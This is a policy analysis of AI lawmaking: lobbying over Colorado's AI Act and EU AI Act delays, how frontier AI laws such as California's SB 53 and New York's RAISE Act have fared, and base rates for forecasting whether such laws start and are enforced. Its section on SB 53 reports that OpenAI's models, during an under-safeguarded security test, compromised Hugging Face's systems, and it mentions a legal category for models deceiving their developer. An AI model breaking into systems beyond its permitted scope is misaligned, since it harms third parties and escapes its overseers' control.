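### Who lobbied in Colorado

Lobbying on Colorado's act was heavy, but the technology industry did not do all of it. According to an Axios count quoted in Business Law Today, roughly 150 lobbyists representing more than 100 companies and organisations worked on Rodriguez's bill in August 2025. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, attributed all 150 to the technology industry and noted that Colorado has only 100 legislators.

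The registrations are more mixed. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), a record from the first days of the session, lists 47 registrations for 23 clients, with some lobbyists registered for four clients each. The clients include Microsoft, Amazon and eBay, but also United Airlines, an association of mortgage lenders, a council of behavioural health providers, the state labour federation, and associations of the state's cities and counties. Fourteen clients wanted amendments, six were monitoring the bill, three supported it and none opposed it. "Amending" could mean anything from tidying up a definition to removing the liability clause.

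A hundred interested organisations is a lot for a Colorado bill, but not unheard of. Axios (2026) found that more than 200 had hired lobbyists to follow a worker safety bill in the 2026 session, and that nine other bills had each drawn more than 100. Clients paid Colorado lobbyists a record $69.6 million in the 2023–24 fiscal year, according to Axios' *Capitol Pulse* (2024), but that total covers every subject, and nobody seems to have worked out how much of it concerned AI.

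The other side had organised as well. At the first hearing on Rodriguez's August bill, 26 witnesses supported it, 14 asked for amendments, 3 opposed it and 2 were neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). The supporters included AARP, which represents older Americans, the ACLU and several unions. Rodriguez also had power as majority leader, and he replaced two members of the appropriations committee the day before it approved the bill by one vote, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate committee gives green (well, maybe yellow) light to artificial intelligence bill* (2025).

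Businesses had different interests. Developers wanted to avoid paying for their customers' conduct, while employers, hospitals and schools mainly wanted less paperwork and would have benefited from shifting some of it to developers. These differences hardly showed in August 2025, when the state chamber of commerce sided with the technology industry against joint liability. They were clearer at the May 2026 hearing on the replacement act. The Colorado Technology Association supported the bill, while the chamber, the credit-reporting industry's association and a start-up group still wanted amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The technology association had good reason to support the bill, which made vendors liable only for their own share of the fault.

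The chamber had already influenced how the bill came about. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that Polis set up the working group on the chamber's recommendation and that some of its meetings were not public. The bill was almost identical to the group's draft, except that Rodriguez cut the cure period from a maximum of 90 days to 60 and made it expire in 2030. He had called the longer version a "get-out-of-jail-free card". He told a Senate committee that the money spent on the issue could have built a new wing for the capitol.

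### What companies asked for in Brussels

The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The figures come from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which used the EU's register of lobbyists. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) puts Meta's share at €10 million and Microsoft's and Apple's at €7 million each. The two groups also counted 146 industry meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to Particle News' *Big Tech supercharges Brussels lobbying as EU weighs digital rule rollbacks*. These totals also cover data protection, competition and online platforms,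 so, like Colorado's, they are a poor measure of lobbying on AI.

The most prominent request for a delay came from the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral. On 3 July 2025 they published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, Euronews (2025) reported. Until then, lobbying against the rules had come mainly from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. Start-ups had published a similar letter a few days earlier. Smaller firms argued more narrowly in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, that the standards would not be ready when the high-risk duties began.

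The Commission first refused a delay. A spokesman said there was "no stopping the clock", according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. Less than five months later, the Commission proposed one.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk systems (company letter, 2025) | 16 months for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems; 12 months for AI in regulated products |
| Two-year pause for general-purpose models (same letter) | No pause; duties began on 2 August 2025 |
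| Pause for the whole act until at least August 2028 (position paper, below) | Granted only for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| A ban on AI-made intimate images that spares systems with effective safeguards (same paper) | The ban covers general image generators only if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, among other conditions |

The last two requests come from *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register. It was written when the European Parliament and the Council had each taken a position on the amendment but had not yet agreed on one.

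Companies therefore got a good part of what they wanted on high-risk systems and very little on general-purpose models. The company letter may not have started the discussion of a delay, since the executives welcomed "recent discussions" about postponement in it, as quoted by Pinsent Masons. Campaigners had noticed the same discussions. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published that month, objected to a "stop the clock" mechanism after member states met in June. The standards bodies also missed their 31 August deadline, after the Commission had refused a delay and before it proposed one.

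### The case that the laws needed fixing

The best evidence that Colorado was correcting a mistake comes from its attorney general. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told senators in May 2025 that the 2024 act had passed too quickly and would benefit from a one-year delay. He warned that the duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office, even with the changes then under discussion. He belonged to the same party as Rodriguez and had no obvious reason to want less power. However, he was running for governor, which gave him a reason to listen to business.

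Weiser thought that deployers should perhaps only have to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions, without writing impact assessments. If the law required assessments, he thought developers should write them, with an exemption for start-ups. He also thought developers should have a duty of "appropriate testing and oversight".

The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora, who have different political affiliations, asked legislators to amend or delay the act because schools, hospitals and employers would face complex new burdens. They expected it to cost more than $5 million to implement, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

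Even the state could not tell which of its own computer systems the act covered. In 2024 the legislature's analysts assumed it covered none of them. By August 2025, agencies had reached different conclusions, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). The courts still thought it covered their probation software, but the budget committee funded only half a position for compliance. A small employer without a lawyer would have found the act no easier to interpret.

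The most detailed cost estimate, however, is for Rodriguez's August bill, not the 2024 act it would have replaced. Analysts expected the bill to cost at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million a year after that, counting only the courts and the state's central technology office. The probation service alone would have owed disclosures to about 71,000 people a year. If a tenth of them contested the results and each case took 90 minutes, staff would have spent 10,650 hours a year on them, the work of about six full-time employees. Senator Amabile voted against the bill in committee partly because she did not want schools to bear such costs.

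Concern about the cost to government had a basis apart from industry lobbying. Colorado's state and local governments also use software to make decisions about people, so they had a financial interest in lighter duties, and in the spring of 2026 the legislature had a $1.5 billion budget shortfall to close. Legislative Council Staff expected the 2026 act to cost almost nothing beyond writing the rules, because they assumed that agencies could comply within their existing budgets.

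The near-unanimous votes for the 2026 act are weaker evidence than they seem that lawmakers opposed the 2024 act. Weiser had already agreed not to enforce it while xAI's lawsuit was pending, so a senator who liked the old law could not get its protections by voting against the new one. Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told colleagues he was "not happy" that it was less comprehensive.

### What consumer groups and unions lost

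Rodriguez said the new act had been "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" beyond telling people that software had made a decision. EPIC also objects that many of the organisations most likely to use such software are exempt from many of the act's requirements. After the August delay, *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) had warned that the industry would use the extra time to weaken the law or have it repealed. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research institute that had testified in support of Rodriguez's bill.

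Before the August session, consumer groups seemed willing to drop the right of appeal, soften the duty of care and stop requiring firms to report discrimination to the attorney general, according to IAPP. Many of them then supported Rodriguez's August bill, which replaced the law's precautions with joint liability, but the 2026 act included neither.

Advocacy groups and unions disagreed about whether to accept the compromise bill. In May 2026 the ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition, a health consumer group and the state's largest teachers' union testified for it. Consumer Reports, Towards Justice, a communications workers' union and Data & Society, which had all supported the August bill, asked for amendments. Nobody testified against it. Adam Fox, who represented the health consumer group in the working group, warned legislators that changes could upset a compromise in which all sides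 had made concessions. His support is some evidence that the act was a real bargain, though consumer groups agreed to it when the alternative was a law nobody would enforce.

### Where each explanation falls short

Olson's argument fits the fight over joint liability, where a few vendors had a great deal to lose and stopped a bill that most witnesses supported. It fits the EU's rules for general-purpose models much less well. Companies asked in one letter for the same pause on these rules and the high-risk ones. The developers of general-purpose models include some of the biggest lobbying spenders in Brussels, but the EU did not pause the rules for those models.

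A difference in readiness explains this better. According to BeBeez, the Commission presented a final draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models around the start of July 2025, about a month before the duties for those models began. The standards for high-risk systems were still more than a year from completion. This problem fits Pressman and Wildavsky's account, as do New York's two postponements. But their account cannot explain Colorado, where the 2024 act could have started without another agency's approval, or the EU's lower fines for mid-sized firms.

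Wilson's account fits Colorado's quick passage of the law and later retreat, except that the sponsor, Rodriguez, stayed involved. As majority leader, he worked on every major attempt to revise the act for two years and still lost most of it. Wilson's warning may matter more from 2027, because Rodriguez reached his term limit in 2026 and will not be in the Senate to ask why enforcement is slow.

The rules give some support to Stigler's view that agencies serve the firms they regulate. Colorado's attorney general chose the lenient test for "materially influence" that the US Chamber of Commerce had recommended, and New York's department adopted a definition that excludes many tools. But Colorado's August draft also included a demanding human review requirement that the Chamber opposed, and New York's department has won large settlements from Starbucks and DoorDash, which is hard to reconcile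 with Stigler's view. A shortage of technical staff is a simpler explanation for how the department has handled the hiring law.

McCubbins and Schwartz best explain what happened in New York after July 2023. The Council relied on complaints that applicants had no way to make, and the possible violations came to light only when the state's auditors searched for them, in something like what McCubbins and Schwartz call a police patrol. Their account doesn't explain the delays in Colorado or the EU, where legislators postponed the duties before anyone could have complained about a breach.

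The view that legislators were just correcting errors explains why Colorado dropped impact assessments for employers, as Weiser had suggested, and why the EU delayed the start date. It does not explain why Colorado also dropped testing by developers, which Weiser had wanted to keep in some form, or why the EU moved the cut-off that exempts older systems. xAI's lawsuit came too late to explain Colorado's extra cuts, but President Trump's December 2025 order might. Rodriguez blamed both the industry's money and the administration's change of direction.

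### Why success is hard to measure

Lobbyists often support changes that officials already want. The position paper in the German register backed wording that Parliament had already proposed for the ban on AI-made intimate images. If legislators adopt something close to that wording, whoever filed the paper can report a success without having changed anyone's mind. It is also hard to tell how much lobbying affected Colorado's new start date. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser asked for a delay until January 2027, while the bill that industry backed that August would have delayed the act only to October 2026. Polis was also a technology entrepreneur before he entered politics, so he may have needed little persuasion from lobbyists.

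Counts of victories can also overstate lobbying's influence. Of the 15 bills that Colorado's chamber of commerce fought in 2026, it took credit for defeating 13, according to Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026). But if the budget shortfall would have killed nine of those 13 anyway, the chamber's lobbying changed the outcome for only four.

The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) cites research by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that seven of eight major changes the Commission proposed to digital laws, including the AI Act, closely matched industry positions. This shows that companies liked the proposals, but to measure their influence, researchers would also need to count the requests that the Commission ignored. If companies had made 40 requests, for example, seven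 successes would be a rate of under 18 per cent. The two groups' *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) also attributes one proposal, to loosen data protection rules on automated decisions, mainly to insurers rather than technology companies.

Judgments about how much lobbying achieved can also change within months. After the August 2025 session, Michael Simon argued in Business Law Today that the industry had spent heavily for a four-month delay and that wholesale changes in 2026 would be practically impossible. His reading of the text was reasonable because the core duties were unchanged, but legislators repealed most of those duties the following May.

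Cases where officials and industry wanted different things are more informative, but there are few of them. European companies asked for a pause in the general-purpose AI rules and did not get it. Vendors won on joint liability against the Senate majority leader and most consumer groups, then failed to keep the working group's longer cure period. Testing by developers could be another case, because Weiser had argued for it and the 2026 act omits it. But the working group did part of its work in private, so outsiders cannot easily learn who asked to remove the testing requirement or what the consumer groups received in return.

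## How have frontier AI laws fared since they were passed?

Four main laws cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Two of them, California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, began on schedule and have kept their main duties. New York legislators dropped the strictest part of their RAISE Act and accepted a delay of about nine months to get the governor's signature. Illinois's act starts in January 2027. The first real test of these laws came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models compromised another company's computer systems and SB 53 turned out not to cover the incident.

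### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it became the pattern for the other state laws. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated firms, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

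A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

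All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

New York's and Illinois's acts use the same two thresholds. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. They also require large developers to file ownership and contact details with the state and to pay for their own oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

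The EU's AI Act covers more models. With some exceptions for open-source releases, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

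| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | EU duties on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations for the heaviest duties |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | Framework goes to the Commission's AI Office, under the voluntary code of practice |
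| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date at passage | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; Commission's power to fine a year later |
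| Start date now | Unchanged | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Other governments are following. Connecticut's June 2026 act on hiring tools and chatbots also covers frontier models, according to Mills. In September the speaker of New York City's council proposed bills that would require outside validation and a kill switch for AI systems sold in the city, as Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*.

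### The price of a signature in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing the text of California's SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, got some of their text restored, and Hochul signed the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026.

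| | New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed | New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
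| Incidents to report | Those showing an increased risk of critical harm, including failures of safety controls | Mostly those that caused death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Attorney general and the homeland security division | Attorney general, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules |

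These changes delayed and narrowed the act, although it gained a dedicated regulator. The ninetieth day after the signing was 19 March, so the original text was probably in force for about a week before the amendment replaced it.

eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that industry groups which had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for weaker terms. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry association, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the patchwork of state rules. That is a legitimate aim for a product that firms release nationwide. But Hochul accepted a 72-hour deadline and a new office that California lacks, so the wish to match California can't fully explain why the ban had to go.

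Hochul negotiated changes to New York's law before signing it, so developers there knew the outline of the final law on the day she signed. Polis signed Colorado's act first and then spent two years seeking changes.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security test without enough safeguards, and the models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that other developers then found similar incidents of their own that had previously gone undiscovered or undisclosed. OpenAI later revealed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

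SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, has called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Most categories in that definition require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer, except during a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Before passage, legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

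New York's original text would probably have covered the hack, because it counted a critical failure of technical controls as a reportable incident. If that version had stayed in force after March, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report, though it could have argued that the hack did not show an increased risk of critical harm. The deal made at signing removed this duty a few months before the first incident that seemed to require a report.

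The hack made politicians want stricter rules, whereas in Colorado nearly all the pressure after passage was for lighter ones. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to expand SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A month later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of SB 1047, a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order alone does not bind developers, and SB 53's definition of an incident has not changed.

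### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026, but outsiders quickly found possible breaches. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing state law. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for newer models (Forlini, 2026).

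California responded faster to the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he announced a lawsuit accusing the company of stonewalling the state's investigations and endangering state and private computer systems, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

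AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety. Public nuisance is an old legal claim that California could have brought without SB 53, and it can lead to payments and a court order to stop the harmful conduct. As in Illinois, where applicants sued HireVue under a biometric privacy law, an older and broader law allowed a claim that the new one did not.

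### Compulsory and voluntary audits

Illinois's act is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk SLG reports. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not have to judge the framework's quality.

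Legislators postponed the audit from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits before they passed the bill, according to Rewind 93.5.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Mills calls the law a compliance requirement, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire a verifier. A developer that volunteers for an audit gains a little legal protection, since a court hearing a claim for harm can consider the audit but need not accept its conclusions. An earlier version would have set up a state standards commission, according to the California State Assembly. A companion law creates a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

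California's criteria for auditors are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before any state has defined who is qualified, much as New York City's bias auditors did in 2023.

### Are developers easier to police than employers?

Firms covered by frontier AI laws are much easier to find. New York City would have to search hundreds of thousands of employers for those using unaudited hiring software, while New York State will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed with it. If there are ten, a team of five investigators could devote six months of one person's time to each firm every year. But each of those firms can afford more lawyers than the state can assign to it.

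The coverage test is also harder to avoid. An employer may escape a hiring law by adding a recruiter who glances at the scores, but a developer cannot reduce the computing power already used to train a model. However, the test can miss dangerous models. A start-up that raises $2 billion and earns $100 million is not a "large" developer, however powerful its model, though New York's original spending test would probably have covered it. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power an adaptive computer worm. Outsiders also cannot easily verify how much computing power a firm used.

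Developers announce their models, so anyone can check whether a release came with a framework and a risk summary. The Midas Project did this from outside the company, but a rejected job applicant has no similar way to check the software that scored her. The public can see only the documents, though, because incidents happen inside the firm and California exempts the incident reports it receives from its public records law. Developers found some hacks only when they went looking, which suggests that a firm may not know about its own incidents.

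SB 53 also requires less that is new. Its findings acknowledge that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, which helps to explain why it started on time while Colorado's impact assessments never did. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained to Fortune about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because a firm can adopt whatever safety plan it likes. The penalty for breaking that plan also gives a cautious firm a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to outside testing before every release risks a $1 million fine if it skips the testing once, while one that promises only to "consider" outside testing risks no fine for skipping it. The second developer must still describe its approach, and any firm that weakens its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, which gives critics something to challenge.

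Severe incidents attract attention that biased hiring software does not. One hack led to a subpoena, a governor's order and a lawsuit within months, while New York City's hiring law has gone more than three years without a public fine. But severe incidents are rare, so an agency may go years without a case to learn from, and the first serious one may be the disaster the law was meant to prevent. American fines are also small relative to the harm such an incident could do. An employer in Colorado could owe up to $19 million for failing to explain 950 rejections, while a frontier developer that hid a critical safety incident would face at most $1 million in California for that violation. For a firm earning $50 billion, that is 0.002 per cent of revenue. The EU's 3 per cent ceiling would allow a fine of $1.5 billion on the same firm.

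### Few firms, few experts

The states have funded frontier oversight better than hiring oversight, at least on paper. New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of running their frontier laws, while Colorado budgeted for less than half of one full-time lawyer. In the EU, the AI Office can now recover its costs when it establishes a breach, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). California's attorney general was still "beefing up" his office's expertise in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

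Money does not solve the shortage of people who can judge whether a developer's tests are sound. Many of them work for the developers, which can pay far more than a state agency. Outside evaluators also depend on the developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face hack using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

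This makes capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, more likely than in hiring. If an Illinois auditor had four clients that each paid $2 million a year, losing one after a harsh report would cut its income by a quarter. The ban on fees that depend on the result would not stop the client from hiring another auditor the next year. A handful of developers can also coordinate their lobbying more easily than thousands of employers can, as Olson's theory predicts.

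Competition works against capture because it gives developers a reason to report a rival's breach. Victims can also have the skill to understand what happened to them, as Hugging Face did. Insiders may matter most. SB 53 protects employees who assess safety risks when they report a violation to the attorney general, and lets them sue if the firm retaliates. The four algorithmic decision laws give the call-centre vendor's employees no comparable protection. But legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection before it passed, so an outside tester who sees a developer ignore its own framework has less reason to speak up.

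## How should this record be used to forecast frontier AI regulation?

Predicting whether a bill will ever bind anyone is a separate task from predicting whether it will pass, and a harder one. Forecasters on Metaculus, answering a question by PhilippSchoenegger (2021), expected the EU AI Act to pass on 30 May 2024, nine days after it did. Two and a half years later, the act's rules for high-risk systems still do not apply. Someone who predicted in April 2024 that Colorado's AI bill would become law would have been right within weeks, but wrong to predict that its duties would begin on 1 February 2026.

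### Three events to check

"Binding" is too vague to score, so a forecaster can replace it with three events that have yes-or-no answers:

- **On-time start.** The main duties begin on the date set at passage and stay in force.
- **Two years intact.** For two years after the measure becomes law, no amendment or rule removes duties or reduces the systems or firms covered. An American state law becomes law on signature, and an EU regulation on entry into force.
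- **Enforcement.** Within two years of the duties starting, a public authority announces a fine, order, settlement or lawsuit under that law.

The two-year limit is arbitrary, and the classification of some laws depends on it. Polis signed Colorado's replacement act three days before the 2024 act's two years were up, and the EU's amendment entered into force five days before the EU law reached the limit. With an eighteen-month limit, both laws would have counted as intact.

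Forecasts of enforcement should also count only actions brought under the law itself. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older legal claims, so it is not enforcement of SB 53, though someone scoring the forecast less strictly might count it.

### Choosing laws by a rule

The four main algorithmic decision laws are a poor sample because most of them attracted attention by running into trouble. Suppose governments pass 20 laws and 12 start on time. If researchers write about all 8 late laws but only 3 of the on-time ones, a reader who counts from that coverage will find that 3 of 11, or 27 per cent, started on time, when the true share is 60 per cent.

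A fairer sample would select laws by a rule that ignores how they turned out. One such rule includes any American or EU measure that regulates private firms' use of automated decisions or AI on individuals, either in hiring or across several sectors, if its main duties were originally due by 5 December 2026. This adds four measures to the original four: Illinois's HB 3773, Utah's AI act, Texas's AI act and the article on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The list is incomplete, since Maryland's 2020 law on facial recognition in job interviews would also qualify.

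The GDPR became law in May 2016 and applied on schedule two years later. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. By April 2019 Finland's regulator had ordered a credit company to explain its logic well enough for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision (Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*).

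The serious challenge to the article came in November 2025, nine years after the GDPR became law, when the Commission proposed to replace its rule, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A Council draft of February 2026 appears to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A two-year test would have missed the threat either way.

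Utah's act took effect on 1 May 2024 and required firms to tell customers in certain cases that they were dealing with generative AI. Two bills signed in March 2025 narrowed these disclosure duties (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). One also gave the state's consumer protection division the power to write rules and enforce them, according to the Utah Legislature. The other postponed the act's expiry to 1 July 2027 (Utah Legislature, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Revisions*). No enforcement case under the act seems to have become public in its first two years.

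Texas legislators bargained over their AI law before passing it. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* calls the law signed on 22 June 2025 a significant departure from the comprehensive bill of 2024. It prohibits using AI to discriminate intentionally, but not unintended gaps between groups, which Colorado's 2024 act covered. The law took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that by June nobody had been sued under it and the state had collected no penalties. Taft's *AI Regulation Comes to Texas* explains that the attorney general must give violators 60 days to fix a breach. Texas legislators meet in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so they have not yet had a regular session in which to narrow the act.

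California's ADMT rules do not qualify for the sample until 1 January 2027, but they show how much a regulator can cut before rules enter it. The California Privacy Protection Agency opened its draft for formal comment in November 2024. In February 2025, CalChamber (2025), the state's main business lobby, asked the agency to limit the opt-out duties to significant decisions made without human involvement and to remove the restrictions on behavioural advertising. Governor Newsom wrote to the agency in April to support a rollback, and in May its board made both changes.

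LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway* reports the agency's estimates that the changes would cut firms' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and remove 90 per cent of the businesses originally covered. Two officials who favoured stricter rules had recently left the agency, so the changes can't be attributed to the Chamber's letter alone. The board adopted the May text unchanged in July, by 5 votes to 0, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The state approved the rules on 23 September 2025, and there seem to have been no cuts since. Someone scoring the rules against the November draft would have recorded a failure within six months.

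Connecticut's act also falls outside the sample for now. Its first provisions took effect on schedule on 1 October 2026, including a duty to say in layoff notices whether AI or other technological change was a cause, according to Mills. The main duties on hiring software start a year later. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that these duties require disclosure but not risk assessments, and that the act avoids the term "algorithmic discrimination".

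| Law | On-time start | Two years intact | Enforcement within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview act | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Yes, arguably | No |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | No | No | No chance to enforce |
| EU high-risk rules | No | No | Not yet in application |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Yes | Yes | Open until January 2028 |
| Utah AI act | Yes | No | None known |
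| Texas AI act | Yes | Open until June 2027 | Open until January 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total with an answer** | **5 of 8** | **4 of 7** | **1 of 4** |
| California ADMT rules | Due January 2027 | Open until September 2027 | Open until January 2029 |
| Connecticut hiring duties | Due October 2027 | Open until mid-2028 | Open until October 2029 |

New York City's "yes, arguably" reflects the dispute over whether the city's definition of an AEDT narrowed the law.

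### Working out the base rate

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an event happened. With very few cases the raw share is misleading, since one success in one attempt does not make the next success certain. A standard correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so if an event happened in k of n cases, the estimate for the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

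One of the four main laws, Illinois's, started on time, so the estimated chance of an on-time start is (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/6, about 33 per cent. In the wider sample, five of eight laws started on time, which gives 6/10, or 60 per cent. The choice of comparison laws changes the estimate by 27 percentage points. Adding Maryland's law to the wider sample would raise its estimate to 7/11, about 64 per cent, if that law began on time.

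Frontier AI laws provide a third sample. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models started on schedule, New York's RAISE Act did not, and Illinois's act has not yet reached its start date. With two of three on time, Laplace's rule of succession, (2+1)/(3+2), again gives a 60 per cent chance that the next such law will start on schedule.

| Sample | On-time start | Two years intact | Enforcement |
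|---|---|---|---|
| Four main laws | 1 of 4: 33% | 2 of 4: 50% | 0 of 2: 25% |
| Wider sample of eight | 5 of 8: 60% | 4 of 7: 56% | 1 of 4: 33% |
| Frontier laws | 2 of 3: 60% | 1 of 2: 50% | No cases: 50% |

The 50 per cent in the last cell comes entirely from the formula's two imaginary cases, because no frontier law has finished its two years of enforcement. The 60 per cent for frontier laws is not much better supported. If the forecaster begins by treating every underlying rate as equally likely, three cases leave a 90 per cent range of 25 to 90 per cent.

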